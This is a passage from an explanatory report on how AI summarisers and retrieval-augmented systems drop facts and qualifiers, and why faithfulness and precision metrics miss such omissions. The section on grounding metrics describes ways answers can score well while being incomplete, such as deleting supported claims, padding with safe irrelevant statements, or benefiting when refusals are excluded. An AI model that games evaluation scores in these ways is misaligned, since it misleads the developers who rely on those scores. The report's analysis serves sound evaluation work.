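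The prompt caused some of the omissions. The team had misread an earlier recommendation and told GPT-4 to "remove information about the size of the bags". Six of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions in the dilution sections were about the volume of the infusion bag, which nurses need to know. An investigator should read the prompt before attributing an omission to the model.

Even with these losses, the guides became only slightly easier to read. Readability improved by about a third of a school year on one formula and not at all on another. The pharmacists more often preferred the new versions, but they noted that GPT-4 had sometimes shortened the text by leaving information out.

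### Findings without their qualifiers

A generator can also keep a finding but drop the words that limit it, such as who took part, at what dose, for how long and how certain the result is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured a related tendency in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it did any of three things that the original text did not: describe a result as true of a whole category of people or things, put a result in the present tense, or recommend an action.

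One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. That summary left out the doses, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also called the drug safe, which the quoted conclusion did not.

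The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for 100 medical abstracts and their summaries. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
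| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind, but did not test this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, so the same instruction can help one model and harm another.

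The paper recommends Claude models because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weaker support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than it sounds, because its summaries had twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance with only 100 summaries.

Human experts generalised less than the models. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service that summarises medical research for doctors, had covered 100 of the full articles in the study. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. These experts were writing for other doctors, so summaries from a university press office might have generalised more.

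This measure only partly captures lost qualifiers. It counts a summary saying that coffee "does not" increase extra heartbeats when the abstract said it "did not", although few readers would act differently. It can also miss a summary that leaves out the dose but keeps the past tense, and it doesn't detect whether a rating such as "low certainty" was dropped. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but most of the newer ones generalised more than the older ones, so it would be unwise to assume without a fresh test that the problem has gone away.

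### Disagreement the reader never sees

When passages disagree, a generator can report the disagreement or pick one side without mentioning the other. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) measure how often trustworthy sources disagree. They collected 102 patient handbooks from US transplant centres and 1,115 questions from patients. A model answered each question from one relevant handbook at a time, and a language model then compared every pair of answers.

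In 79% of the pairs, at least one handbook did not address the question. Of the 1.2 million pairs in which both addressed it, 75.4% gave compatible advice with different details and 12.9% gave meaningfully different advice. For example, one centre allowed exercise six weeks after a transplant and another after eight to twelve. Fewer than 0.1% directly contradicted each other. These rates are approximate, because the judge sometimes confused different details with different advice, and a failed search could make two handbooks look less alike than they are.

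Each answer in the study drew on a single handbook, so the study can't show what a model would write if it received two. A check for outright contradictions would miss more than 99% of the differences in advice that the study found. For example, a patient who reads only "you can exercise after six weeks" would not learn that other centres recommend waiting longer.

A generator might settle such a difference by following the majority of its passages, the order they come in, or what it learned in training. Order has some direct support. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) varied the positions of politically slanted documents and measured the slant of the answer. Llama and Gemma models gave more weight to the documents at the beginning, and the weights differed from model to model. A linear model described the results well. A simple version for k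 documents is:

slant of answer ≈ w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ

Here b is −1, 0 or 1 depending on which way a document leans, and w is the weight of its position. Suppose four passages favour a drug and one opposes it. With five equal weights of 0.2, the answer's slant is 0.6 in favour. If the first position has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15, the slant is 0.2 when the contrary passage comes first and 0.7 when it comes last. Retrievers often rank supporting passages higher, so the contrary passage is more likely to be in a position with a low weight. The slant doesn't show whether an answer leaves out the contrary passage, since a heavily slanted answer can still mention it.

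An experimenter could separate the influence of the majority from the model's prior belief by shuffling the passages and reversing the proportions, so that four oppose the drug and one supports it. The model is relying on the passages if its answer also reverses, and probably on its training if the answer stays the same.

In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how contradictory evidence affects medical answers. They took 1,476 medicines from the Australian regulator's consumer leaflets and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and whether it has side effects. For each question, they collected up to 20 abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. A classifier estimated how strongly sentences from each pair of abstracts contradicted each other.

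Five open models then answered from five abstracts at a time. These were either the abstracts most similar to the question (with some weight on recency), those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted the others least. The team scored each answer using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the leaflet from 0 to 1. Averaged across the models, the scores were 0.131 for the most similar abstracts, 0.114 for the most contradictory and 0.118 for the least contradictory.

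Javadi and colleagues conclude that contradictions degrade performance and report an average fall of 18.2%, although their published scores give a fall of about 13%. Most of that fall also appears with the least contradictory abstracts, probably because neither the most nor the least contradictory set was chosen for its similarity to the question. The fairer comparison is between these two sets, whose scores differ by less than 4%.

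The study also can't show whether the models left out the disagreement. The team instructed them to reply "Insufficient evidence" when the abstracts did not support an answer. That may be the right response to conflicting studies, but it would score close to zero because it shares almost no words with a leaflet. The team also capped answers at 256 tokens, so some may have been too short to cover everything in the leaflet. The models were small or old by current standards, with between 0.27 and 47 billion parameters.

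### Changing the writing step

Having the model extract the relevant evidence before it drafts an answer can reduce these losses, because someone can then check the draft against the extracts. But this check won't catch the omission of a warning that the model failed to extract. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* tests a partial remedy, training models on shuffled documents so that they rely less on position. This increased the amount of evidence they extracted and could reduce their bias toward the beginning and end of the input, but the quality of the evidence and citations was lower than after training on unshuffled documents. A developer would still need to measure whether the final answers omitted fewer decisive facts.

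Reasoning before answering seems to help with conflicting documents. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of DeepSeek models varied less with position in "thinking" mode, in which the model first writes out a long chain of reasoning. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in this mode. Without it, the model had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 25 cases and had not cited the most relevant document in 18. The cause was unclear in the other 22. Because the sample included only questions on which thinking helped, it doesn't show how often thinking helps overall. Thinking also makes answers slower and more expensive, and a model can resolve a conflict correctly in its reasoning but still not mention the conflict in its answer.

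More detailed instructions have had mixed results. Alqahtani and colleagues trained one 12-billion-parameter model twice to write discharge instructions, once with a 21-word prompt and once with a 587-word prompt that described what to include, such as medication changes and warning signs. With the longer prompt, single-word overlap with the doctors' versions rose from 16.6% to 42.7% on 3,621 test cases. The exact figures are doubtful because the reported overlap for word pairs was even higher, at 45.8%, and two texts can't share more word pairs than words. Word overlap also doesn't show whether the added matches included the warning signs. In early trials by Jones and colleagues, very prescriptive instructions that had helped human authors led GPT-4 to omit some information and add other information.

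Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a clearer effect on qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Many chat products don't let users change this setting, so this remedy is mainly for developers.

Jones and colleagues also tried to prevent omissions by telling GPT-4 to keep each guide's similarity to the original above 0.9. GPT-4 can't compute that score, and three of the guides scored only 0.88. They recommend that developers calculate such scores outside the model and use ordinary code to check that required items, such as every medicine, are still present. They did not test whether these checks reduce omissions. The similarity check would probably be weaker, because guides that scored well above 0.9 had also lost information.

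A prompt can also require a section on where the sources disagree. Neither Javadi and colleagues nor Li, Padman and Krishnan tested this, but the transplant handbooks suggest that the section should cover differences in doses, timing and patient groups as well as contradictions. The section can draw only on the passages the model received. If the retriever missed both placebo trials of drug X, the model could accurately report that its sources agree, which would make the patient even more confident in an incomplete answer.

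## What do grounding metrics measure, and what do they miss?

Grounding metrics measure how much of an answer its sources support. They cover only what the answer contains, so an answer can get a perfect score no matter how many important facts it leaves out. Several metrics with "recall" in their names can also miss omissions, because they measure recall against a list that may be incomplete.

### From an answer to a faithfulness score

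The best-known grounding metric is faithfulness. A common way to compute it comes from Ragas, an open-source toolkit that grew out of a 2023 paper by Shahul Es and colleagues. According to Ragas' *Faithfulness* documentation, a language model first splits the answer into separate claims. It then decides whether each claim follows from the retrieved passages, and the score is the supported share:

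faithfulness = claims that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the answer

Suppose the question is where and when Einstein was born, and the retrieved passage calls him German-born and gives the date as 14 March 1879. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879" contains two claims. The passage supports the first but not the second, so faithfulness is 0.5. A model that treated the whole sentence as one claim would give it 0, so scores from tools that split answers differently aren't comparable.

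The formula has spread beyond Ragas. Databricks, a data platform company, offers the Ragas version in its evaluation software, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists it. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same formula to short statements called atomic facts. It checks them against an outside source such as Wikipedia, so it measures accuracy rather than agreement with the retrieved passages. A later version, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results.

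Metrics that check claims one at a time can miss errors in how the claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of two men named Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other a figure in American football. A paragraph that mixes their lives can get a FActScore of 100%, because Wikipedia supports every fact in it for one Hanley or the other. Similarly, six accurate findings about a drug can together give a misleading account of it.

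### Citation precision and context precision

Citation metrics check whether the sources that an answer cites support the sentences that cite them. The usual definitions come from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues:

citation recall = statements that their cited passages fully support / all statements in the answer

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations in the answer

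A citation contributes if the cited passages together support the statement, and its own passage either supports the statement alone or is needed for the others to do so. If a sentence cites a trial report that fully supports it and a web page that adds nothing, its citation recall is 1 and its citation precision is 1/2. Citation recall can't reveal an omission, despite its name, because its denominator is the number of statements in the answer. Newer toolkits include similar checks. For example, *AuditKIT* (2026) tests whether citations exist and support the answer. It separately tests whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, which can catch an answer that repeats a superseded guideline.

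Context precision grades the retriever's ranking instead of the answer. Ragas' *Context Precision* averages precision@k, the precision of the first k passages, over the positions where a relevant passage appears:

context precision = sum of precision@k at the relevant positions / relevant passages retrieved

Suppose a retriever returns four passages, and the first and fourth are relevant. The score is (1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. If the retriever had missed the second relevant passage and returned an irrelevant one in fourth place, the score would have been 1.0. Losing a low-ranked relevant passage therefore raises the score, which is worrying because retrievers often rank contrary evidence low. *AuditKIT* divides by the number of relevant passages, retrieved or not, so the same loss would lower its score from 0.75 to 0.5, but somebody must first identify those passages.

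Ragas also has a version for developers who have no reference answer. It judges each passage by comparing it with the generated answer, so a passage that the generator ignored will probably count as irrelevant. In the example of the invented migraine drug X, the retriever found eight needed facts and the generator used only the six favourable ones. Suppose each fact came from its own passage. The score would be 1.0 if the six favourable passages were ranked first, but 0.59 if the kidney warning and the guideline were ranked above them. A developer who tuned the retriever to raise this score would push the warning down the list.

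### Deleting facts from a perfect answer

The answer about drug X has an evidence recall of 6/10 and contains none of the four decisive facts. But the retrieved passages support all six of its statements, so its faithfulness is 6/6, or 1.0.

That gap follows from the formula. Let an answer contain T claims, S of which the passages support. Deleting an unsupported claim changes the score from S/T to S/(T − 1), which is higher as long as the answer has at least one supported claim. Deleting a supported claim changes the score by:

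(S − 1)/(T − 1) − S/T = −(T − S) / (T(T − 1))

Deleting a supported claim slightly lowers the grounding score if other claims in the answer are unsupported. If the passages support every claim, deleting one doesn't change the score, and this is also when a developer is most likely to think the answer is safe. The generator could delete five of its six supported findings about drug X and still score 1.0.

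Adding a decisive fact can even lower the faithfulness score. If the generator added one of the placebo trials from its training data, evidence recall would rise to 7/10, but faithfulness would fall to 6/7 (0.86) because no retrieved passage supports the addition. A developer may reasonably want that penalty, since the reader can't check the added trial against the retrieved passages.

A grounding metric can penalize an answer for admitting a gap in its sources, which is harder to defend. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, used Ragas on 20 answers to questions that the supplied text only partly covered. Ragas flagged at least one unsupported claim in every answer, including five that the study's author had judged clean. It counted arithmetic on supplied figures, advice and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The study doesn't treat this as a flaw,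 because Ragas measures whether a response stays within its context. But an answer would score lower for telling a patient that the sources don't cover kidney disease than for leaving that out.

An answer with no claims has a precision of 0/0, so every tool needs a rule for scoring it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which tested five methods for training models to be more factual, gave such answers a precision of zero. Its results also show how a scoring rule can inflate a model's score. The released model for one method, KnowRL, declined to answer most questions in a test of short facts, but its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 because the metric excluded refusals.

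A model can also raise its precision by adding safe statements. *Core* (2024) suggested that a text could score well by stating the obvious or repeating itself. Amatya and colleagues found that when a model's training had counted any supported claim as correct, 36% of its biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

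### A score of 0.978 with no sources

Answers written without any sources can score higher on a grounding metric than answers written with them, even though they should do badly. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using five retrieval methods, and again with no retrieved passages. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval, and 0.978 without it.

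The scores reflect how DeepEval, the tool they used, treats claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. Under the default method in its *Faithfulness* documentation, a claim counts as truthful if it doesn't contradict anything in the retrieved passages, and with no passages there is nothing to contradict. Ragas requires support, so it would have scored claims in the same answers near zero. Two tools can therefore give nearly opposite "faithfulness" scores to the same text. DeepEval also has an option to penalise ambiguous claims, which is off by default, and a newer mode that checks separately for support and contradiction.

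Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 faithfulness score an artefact and warn against interpreting faithfulness on its own. The problem was visible in other scores, such as answer relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question. Answer relevancy was 0.287 without retrieval and at least 0.658 with it.

The comparison of retrieval methods is more informative about ordinary omissions. Plain dense retrieval had a contextual recall of 0.887, meaning that its passages covered most of the evidence needed. Maximal marginal relevance, which favours variety among passages, had a recall of 0.775. Switching from the first method to the second would therefore have lowered recall by about 11 points, but faithfulness only from 0.897 to 0.893. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the answers, so the absolute scores are uncertain, but faithfulness scores would not reflect such a loss even with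 a perfect judge.

An earlier and larger comparison, *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap across eight RAG systems and 4,162 questions from ten fields. Faithfulness ranged from 88% to 96%, but the answers contained only 44% to 53% of the claims in the reference answers. With the stronger of two retrievers, replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3 70B raised faithfulness from 92.9% to 95.9% and lowered recall of reference claims from 53.0% to 50.4%. Newer models have since superseded all the models tested.

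Ru and colleagues also had people compare 280 pairs of answers for completeness. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, people's preferences had a correlation of 4.9 with Ragas faithfulness, 60.7 with RAGChecker's recall (which uses a reference answer), and 71.9 with a second human annotator. This comparison favours metrics like RAGChecker's, because the annotators read critiques that GPT-4 had written by comparing each answer with the same reference. Ragas faithfulness also had a correlation of only 8.2 with judgments of correctness, so weak judging or a lack of variation in the scores may explain part of the result. Still, with a correlation so close to zero, faithfulness can't be used as a stand-in for completeness.

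### Complete fact lists from motor racing and weather

Most studies can only estimate recall, since nobody knows every fact that a good answer should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, June 2026) avoided this problem by using timing data from Formula 1 motor racing, which record when each car stops, which tyres it takes and where it finishes. Fixed rules turned these records into 7,253 strategic decisions, each with a list of the facts that an explanation should cover. When a driver tried to overtake a rival by stopping earlier, the list included both drivers' stops, the outcome and the time gained.

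Santillana gave six models the data for a sample of 207 decisions and asked for explanations in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A language model extracted claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the data. The table shows precision (P), recall (R) and the F1 score.

| Model | English P | English R | English F1 | Portuguese P | Portuguese R | Portuguese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
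| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 46% of the facts and ranked last on F1. Claude had the lowest precision but covered 84% of the facts and ranked first on F1. A buyer who chose by precision would have picked Grok despite its omissions.

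Grok fell from first on precision to last on F1, but the margins were narrow. It led GPT-5.5 by 0.001 on precision and trailed Gemini by 0.009 on F1. The wide gap in recall is better evidence that precision barely distinguished models that left out very different amounts. All six models were within about seven points of one another on Portuguese precision, while their recall ranged from 46% to 84%.

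The ranking changes less in English. Claude and Grok held the top two places on both precision and F1 but swapped order, although DeepSeek rose from last on precision to third on F1. The English comparison is also less even, because a content filter blocked about a third of the English inputs for Grok and DeepSeek.

Santillana repeated the test with five of the models on US weather records, using 150 records in each language. Each forecast was supposed to cover the temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest precision (0.864) and by far the highest recall (0.850), while the other four models covered only about half the facts. The effect was weaker overall, which Santillana attributes to the small number of facts in a weather record.

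To test whether models left things out because nobody had asked them to be thorough, Santillana told five models in English to state every fact about racing that the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini improved. Average precision rose from 0.84 to 0.87, so a developer looking only at precision would have kept the new prompt.

Most of that fall came from Grok, whose recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Without Grok, the average falls only from about 0.55 to 0.52. Such a large drop is odd when the model was asked to cover every fact. Santillana separately warns that failed requests to the claim extractor can be scored as zero, which lowers recall. This fault reversed a ranking during the project until a second scoring run. The paper doesn't link it to Grok's result, but anyone repeating the experiment should check for it. The results still show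 that asking for completeness doesn't reliably produce it. In NOHARM, the test of medical advice, a similar request did help general models, so the effect must depend on the task or the wording.

Both subjects are narrow. The models received all the data, so the study measures only facts lost in writing, not in retrieval. The lists are complete only for the types of fact that the rules cover. One model named a driver and described a title fight, neither of which was in the data, and still got a perfect precision score because the program had no category for such claims. The lists also give every fact equal weight, although a missing lap number in a race report does little harm. The study can't show how often models drop a safety warning.

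Santillana also trained several small models on template answers that stated the key facts. They reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of about 0.97, so high precision doesn't require low recall. But the models may have learned little more than the templates, and would need to be tested on less predictable text.

### What "recall" metrics divide by

A recall score depends on the list in its denominator. Ragas' *Context Recall* splits a reference answer into claims and checks them against the retrieved passages:

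context recall = reference claims that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the reference answer

Context recall measures the retriever's performance, so it can't detect when the generator leaves out a warning that was retrieved. The OECD catalogue describes the metric as "ensuring that no critical details are omitted", but the formula covers only details in the reference answer. Suppose a developer's reference answer on drug X lists only the six favourable findings. The retriever found all six, so context recall is 1.0, and the two missing placebo trials don't affect the score.

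RAGChecker uses the same formula under the name "claim recall". It also reports the share of all reference claims that the answer contains, and a "context utilization" score that corresponds to utilization as defined earlier. With these three scores, a developer can see how much evidence each stage lost.

Ru and colleagues define the reference as a complete and correct answer, but their test set can't guarantee that its references are complete. For seven of the ten fields it drew on, GPT-4 turned short human answers into longer ones. The team kept only the long answers in which every claim was supported by the annotated passages. This check measures precision, so a reference could pass it and still omit a contrary study.

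Writing a reference for every question is often impractical. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers it infeasible to define the complete set of expected facts for open-ended questions, and uses a number, K, in place of a list. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer, then:

recall@K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with K = 7, a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57, which fits an answer with six supported claims out of 14. Unlike precision alone, F1@K penalises very short answers, but it counts claims regardless of what they are about. The answer on drug X gets full recall with K = 6 and 0.6 with K = 10. Adding four favourable findings would raise the second figure to 1.0, even if the answer still omitted the warning, the guideline and both placebo trials.

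The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Amatya and colleagues set it to 20 for one set of questions and 19 for another, the median numbers of claims in an earlier pool of answers. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to deriving the target from models' behaviour, because the right number of facts depends on the question and what the reader needs. If every model in the pool tends to be brief, K will be low and brief answers will look complete. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K, the evidence source or the judge affected the results more than any of the training methods they tested.

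Jafari and colleagues instead build a list of facts. They search for documents on the question, have a language model extract facts from them, and merge the duplicates. Another model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list.

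This improves on counting to K because facts that aren't on the list don't count toward recall. But a fact that the search misses won't be on the list, so a retriever with the biases described earlier could leave the same contrary trial out of both the answer and the test. Salience may also be a poor measure of how much harm an omission could do. A warning for people with kidney disease isn't central to the topic of migraine, but it may be the most important fact for some patients.

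Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. All six models they tested did so on biographies and on a set of general writing tasks, but on the third set, LongFact, three of the six had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest gap, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision, partly because it wrote the longest answers.

Commercial tools add to the confusion over names. Splunk's *RAG overview* recommends a score called "Completeness" for detecting when important details from the retrieved passages are left out of the answer, which is what utilization measures. The score would catch the missing kidney warning, which was in the passages, but not the missing placebo trials.

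The table applies these measures to the answer about drug X. It assumes that every statement cites one supporting passage and that any reference answer a measure needs contains all ten facts.

| Measure | What it divides by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| Citation precision | Citations in the answer | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| Citation recall | Statements in the answer | 6/6 = 1.0 |
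| Recall@K, with K = 6 | A chosen number | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| Ragas context recall, RAGChecker claim recall | Claims in the reference answer | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Completeness, as Splunk uses the word | Needed facts in the retrieved passages | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Evidence recall | Facts that experts say the answer needs | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Recall of decisive evidence | Decisive facts among those | 0/4 = 0 |

### The case for precision scores

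Faithfulness is still a useful metric, because fabrication does harm and readers can't easily spot it. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that a hallucinated response can be fluent and authoritative, and looks just like a correct one until someone compares it with the source. Faithfulness automates that comparison. A low score means the generator is at fault, since the metric takes the retrieved passages as given.

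The main practical advantage of grounding metrics is that they don't need a list of what the answer should have contained. A company can compute them for every answer its system gives, including answers to questions nobody anticipated. Measuring recall takes far more work. Kim and colleagues needed 18 medical experts to assess answers to 200 questions.

Measuring only recall would also encourage bad answers, since a system could raise its score by copying every passage it retrieved, including false ones. When Santillana asked for summaries of whole races, the models tended to write too much. DeepSeek covered 42% of the facts, but the data supported only 49% of its claims.

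The two scores are best reported separately. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats faithfulness and completeness as distinct qualities and notes that an answer can be faithful but incomplete. A single combined figure, such as F1 or Chaganti's "trustworthy coverage", is convenient for ranking systems but hides which of the two scores is low. A developer can check faithfulness on every live answer and measure recall on a smaller set of questions for which experts have listed the facts and marked the decisive ones.

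## How do you score an answer against an expert evidence set?

Experts list the facts that a good answer needs, and a grader then marks which of them an answer contains. The score is the share of listed facts in the answer, sometimes with extra weight on facts that are dangerous to leave out. These scores rank whole systems fairly reliably, even when a language model does most of the listing and marking. They are much less reliable for a single answer, and the choice of facts and weights can change which system comes first.

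### Building the set

For the question about drug X, the invented migraine drug, the experts would look for decisive evidence, such as studies in trial databases that found no effect, warnings in the regulator's notices, and recommendations in current guidelines. They should search independently of the system under test, so that their list doesn't miss the same evidence.

The experts split what they find into nuggets, and how finely they split it affects the score. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a question about African rulers and the slave trade. A language model proposed a single nugget saying that these rulers sold war captives, criminals and debtors, while the human assessor's list had a separate nugget for each group. An answer that mentions only war captives earns one of the assessor's three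 nuggets, but at most half credit for the model's single nugget.

The experts then label each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The must-have statements in Kim and colleagues' medical study were in effect vital nuggets. Two labels are too coarse when some omissions could injure someone and others would only make the answer less complete. Experts can instead rate the harm of omitting each fact, as the NOHARM raters did for medical actions on a scale from 1 to 9, and give more harmful omissions more weight.

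Experts will disagree about some of these labels. In the TREC evaluations of 2024, the assessor who prepared a question's nuggets also manually graded its answers. This keeps the interpretation consistent but provides no second opinion. If several experts label the nuggets independently, they can settle most differences by majority vote or discussion. For the rest, an evaluator can score the answers both ways and see whether the disagreement changes the result.

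Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *The Great Nugget Recall* that assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand, and about an hour to edit a list that a language model had drafted. They worked from documents that assessors had already judged relevant, so finding the evidence would take more time.

### The pyramid method and TREC

TREC's question-answering track used this method in 2003 for questions that needed several facts in reply. Assessors at NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, listed the facts for each question and decided which were vital. They then read every answer and marked the facts it contained.

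The pyramid method, published in 2004 for judging summaries, added weights. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fact counts for more if more of the human-written summaries include it. The weight measures how many people thought a fact worth including, which can differ greatly from the harm of omitting it. If four people summarise the evidence on drug X, and all four mention the main trial result but only one mentions the kidney warning, the result gets a weight of 4 and the warning a weight of 1.

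TREC returned to scoring with nuggets in 2024, in a track for RAG systems. The track used 301 questions from Bing's search logs and a collection of 113 million passages, and limited each answer to 400 words. The 2025 edition replaced these short questions with longer requests. One was about the societal impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training. The organisers broke each request into sub-topics and measured how many an answer covered (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

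An answer covers a sub-topic if it fully states at least one of the nuggets that belong to it. This standard is lenient, because an answer about drug X could cover the sub-topic "safety" by mentioning nausea while omitting kidney disease. The best system that assessors graded by hand covered 70% of the sub-topics but only 39% of the vital nuggets.

### How AutoNuggetizer works

AutoNuggetizer is the program that the TREC organisers built to automate nugget evaluation. In 2024 it used GPT-4o and worked in four steps:

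1. It collects passages that a human assessor or another language model has judged at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages in batches and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, in order of importance.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o reads each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

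Some details of this procedure could cause omissions. The instructions in the second step include "Prefer nuggets that provide more interesting information", which may exclude a routine warning about kidney disease. The twelve-word limit on nuggets leaves enough room for such a warning, but hardly enough for a trial result with its dose, duration and patient group. The cut to 20 nuggets occasionally removes a vital one.

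Let s be 1 for a supported nugget, 0.5 for a partly supported one and 0 for any other. Pradeep and colleagues define three basic scores:

all = sum of s over all nuggets / number of nuggets

vital = sum of s over vital nuggets / number of vital nuggets

weighted = (sum of s over vital nuggets + 0.5 × sum of s over okay nuggets) / (number of vital nuggets + 0.5 × number of okay nuggets)

Each score also has a strict version, in which partial support counts as 0. The strict vital score was the main measure in 2024 and 2025.

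These scores don't measure whether a source supports the fact, so some evaluations add that requirement. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related test of multilingual reports, counts a nugget only if the report states it correctly and supports it with a citation. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) uses a similar rule. Under such a rule, a system that mentions one of drug X's placebo trials from memory gets no credit for it. Evaluators should record this case separately from an answer that never mentions the trial.

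### Agreement with human assessors

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for 45 submitted systems on 56 questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On the 36 questions for which assessors had edited a drafted list, τ for the strict vital score was 0.887. If there are no ties, the two methods put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. On the 20 questions for which assessors wrote the list from scratch, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs.

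Agreement on individual questions was much lower. For the edited lists, the average τ within a question was 0.490, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Errors on single questions partly cancel out when scores are averaged over many questions. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version is inadequate for debugging individual answers, which someone investigating an omission needs to do.

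The slave-trade question shows how far apart two scores for one answer can be. Using its own list, GPT-4o found four of nine vital nuggets fully supported, for a strict vital score of 0.44. The human assessor, using an edited list, found one of six, for a score of 0.17. The gap comes partly from the lists, since three of the assessor's six vital nuggets were only "okay" on a list GPT-4o made from the same judged documents. It also comes partly from the grading. The answer says that the rulers' involvement was crucial to the success and expansion of the trade. The assessor gave no credit for the nugget that their cooperation enabled the trade on a large scale, but another assessor might well have.

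Agreement improved when people prepared the nuggets and GPT-4o only graded the answers. For the edited lists, the average τ within a question rose from 0.490 to 0.662. This division of labour makes sense because experts prepare each list once, while someone has to grade every new answer from every system.

The level of the scores still depends on who does the grading. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27.2% of the edited nuggets as fully supported where they marked 35.6%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the human graders. It gave higher strict vital scores on the same nuggets for all 20 systems that Upadhyay and colleagues list with hand-graded scores, averaging about 0.34 against 0.25. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared.

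### Scoring the retrieved passages as a set

An evaluator can also check a nugget list against the retrieved passages, before any writing takes place. Ordinary relevance scores grade passages one at a time, so five passages that all report the same favourable trial of drug X can get a perfect score. CoverageBench instead grades the passages together. Its simplest measure is subtopic recall:

subtopic recall at k = nuggets found in the top k passages / all nuggets for the question

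It would be 1/10 for those five passages. This is retrieval recall as defined earlier, with facts as the unit. A second measure, α-nDCG, also accounts for order and repetition. A passage gets less credit for a nugget that higher-ranked passages already contain. With α set to 0.5, the second passage containing a nugget gets half as much credit for it as the first, and the third gets a quarter.

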